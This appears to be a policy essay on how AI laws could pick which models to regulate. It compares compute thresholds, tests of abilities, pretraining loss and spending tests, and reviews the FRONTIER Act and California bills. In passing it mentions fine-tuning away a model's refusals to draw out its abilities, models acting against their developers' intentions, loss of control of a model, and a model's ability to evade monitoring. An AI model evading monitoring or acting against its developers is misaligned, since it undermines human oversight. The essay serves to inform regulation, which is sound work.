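If legislators care about dangerous abilities, the most direct trigger is a test for them, but such a test is hard to specify. To test whether a model helps a non-expert make a biological weapon, an evaluator needs particular tasks, a comparison with what the same person could do using a search engine, and a pass mark. The evaluator must also decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. A model that fails a hacking task on its first attempt may succeed with better tools, a hundred attempts or a little fine-tuning to remove its refusals. If the law does not fix these conditions, two competent evaluators can reach opposite results for the same model.

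The result also arrives much later than a compute estimate. Suppose pretraining takes three months, reinforcement learning one month and a thorough evaluation six weeks. The developer can test saved copies during the run, but it won't have a result for the finished model until five and a half months after the start. A law that applies only once the result is in can't require the developer to secure its computers before training begins, or to limit what its own staff do with the model in the meantime. Further training then makes the result outdated. Testing also carries risks, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

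Someone also has to evaluate the models. Developers know their models best but have an interest in the result. Outside firms need customers, and Stanciuc reports a warning from Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI that without licensing they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic's draft would only require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would have the department license them, and revoke a firm's licence if models it approved turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the firm had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. AB 1 has the state assign the evaluators, so developers can't choose their own, but the state must find enough qualified people.

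Using abilities as the trigger would also mean testing every model to find out which ones the law covers. The pending bills avoid this by using compute to select models and requiring testing, among other duties, only for those. This approach works only if the models worth testing are above the threshold.

#### Pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss, a measure that falls between compute and a test of abilities. On November 22, 2026, he published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would agree not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. These limits would be voluntary, but a legislature could also use loss to decide which models a law covers.

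The loss is the average of how surprised the model is by each token:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Perplexity, the term Pachocki uses, is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures loss on internal code it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

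If a developer finds better data or a better design and uses the same compute, the model's loss falls but the operation count stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter known as Tenobrus, at the evaluation group METR, who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone for this reason. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A drop of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one. These figures don't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, so they can't show how far a compute threshold has fallen behind.

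Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with the company's own loss curve and three objections. The most important is that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) also reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

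Kaplan also argued that developers could easily manipulate the measure. A company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay within the limit with almost no downside. Finally, he objected that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

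Loss figures from different companies are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own private code. A shared test would need text that no model had trained on, held by someone all the companies trusted. It would also have to measure loss per character, since different models divide the same text into different tokens.

These objections are convincing reasons not to use loss as the only trigger. SB 53's operation count at least includes reinforcement learning, and a developer cannot lower that count as easily as it could worsen a loss figure. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He would track it alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A regulator could treat a fall in loss as an early warning that a model deserves testing,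 even if its compute looks modest.

### A threshold that moves

Legislators could keep the operation count as the measure and let an agency change the threshold, as SB 1047 would have done. An agency can respond to new evidence faster because it does not have to wait for a legislature to amend the law.

The FRONTIER Act lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the 10^26 figure and the money thresholds, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and choose the level that best covers the models that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that do not. This choice must take into account advances in algorithms, which point toward a lower figure. If the review found dangerous models at 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could publish that finding but could not lower the threshold to cover them.

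This restriction prevents an agency from repeatedly expanding its own authority over developers, and it gives smaller companies some certainty. An agency that could lower the threshold as well as raise it could use that power to cover a company it disliked. A legislature could limit that risk by requiring published evidence and a long notice period. The FRONTIER Act already delays any change for at least 180 days, so its drafters had a milder safeguard available than this restriction.

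SB 27 would use a fixed 10^25 threshold to determine which models count. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the bill's R&D caps every quarter, so the caps could become stricter within months even though the threshold stayed the same.

A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date, adjusts automatically. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, it would also cover a steady number of models each year, which a regulator could plan for. If Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, is the largest run, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If another company then completes a run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 1.5 × 10^26, and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is immediately no longer covered, although its capabilities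 have not changed.

Developers would also have trouble applying the rule, because companies keep the compute of their largest runs secret. A smaller developer couldn't tell before training whether it would be covered, and being able to tell is the main practical advantage of a compute threshold. The regulator could fix this by requiring confidential reports and publishing only the resulting threshold, but a rising threshold would still tend to release efficient models from scrutiny.

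### One efficient developer under each proposal

A hypothetical company has $3 billion in yearly revenue and spends $1.5 billion of it on AI R&D. It has good data and good algorithms, and its best model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, which cost about $11 million in computing. It has never trained a larger model and is not training one now.

| Proposal | Is the company covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
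| 10^25 threshold, as in AB 1 | No | The model is at 80% of the threshold |
| SB 27's $1 billion test | No | It has no model above 10^25, so none of its R&D counts |
| $1 billion spending test alone | Yes | It spends $1.5 billion |
| Test of abilities | If the test finds a dangerous one | Somebody has to test the model first |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Possibly | Efficient pretraining lowers loss, but later training does not |
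| FRONTIER Act | No | The threshold starts at 10^26 and can only rise |
| A tenth of the largest run | No | The threshold is about 5 × 10^25 |
| Threshold that falls as algorithms improve | Yes | It reaches 6.3 × 10^24 by October 2026 |

In the last row, the threshold starts at 10^26 in October 2023 and halves every nine months, as in the earlier projection. Whether the company is covered depends on that rate. If the required compute halves once a year instead, the threshold is still 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, and the company is not covered.

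Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore still not cover this company, and the spending tests in the California bills don't help because they apply only above that figure. The company could stay below the threshold indefinitely by stopping each run at the same point and improving its methods. But another 2 × 10^24 operations of training, costing about $2.8 million, would bring the same model to the threshold, so an inattentive company could cross it with a routine update.

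A spending test without a compute requirement is the simplest way to cover the company before it trains anything. The regulator could then require evaluations and ask for more only if the results were concerning. Companies with harmless models would bear some cost, but a company with $3 billion in revenue can afford an evaluation. A spending test followed by evaluations would still miss a laboratory with $40 million that trains an equally good model for the same $11 million. A falling compute threshold would cover that laboratory, but also many others whose models give no reason for concern.

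### The federal proposals

Congress has not enacted any of these ideas. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released the broadest proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), they wanted comments from companies, researchers and the public before introducing it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained early on that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

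In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as a separate bill, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), its sponsors want duties that increase with the size of the developer and uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

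The bill improves on SB 53 by treating loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, which matters after the Hugging Face break-in. But the model must still have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill counts compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other "substantial modification", but introduces a flaw by defining that term as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters. Such changes use little or no training compute. Methods that do use a lot, such as expanding a model and continuing its pretraining, don't clearly fit the definition.

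The Great American AI Act draft could affect the threshold more than any argument about 10^25. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and that it could conflict with some of California's new requirements. If Congress passed that provision together with the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, the country would probably keep 10^26 as its minimum for those three years, and no agency could lower it.

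As of December 2026, nobody had formally introduced the Great American AI Act. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. California's session starts in earnest on January 4, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. That is less than three months before SB 27's limits are due to begin, and taking effect that soon would ordinarily require a two-thirds vote.
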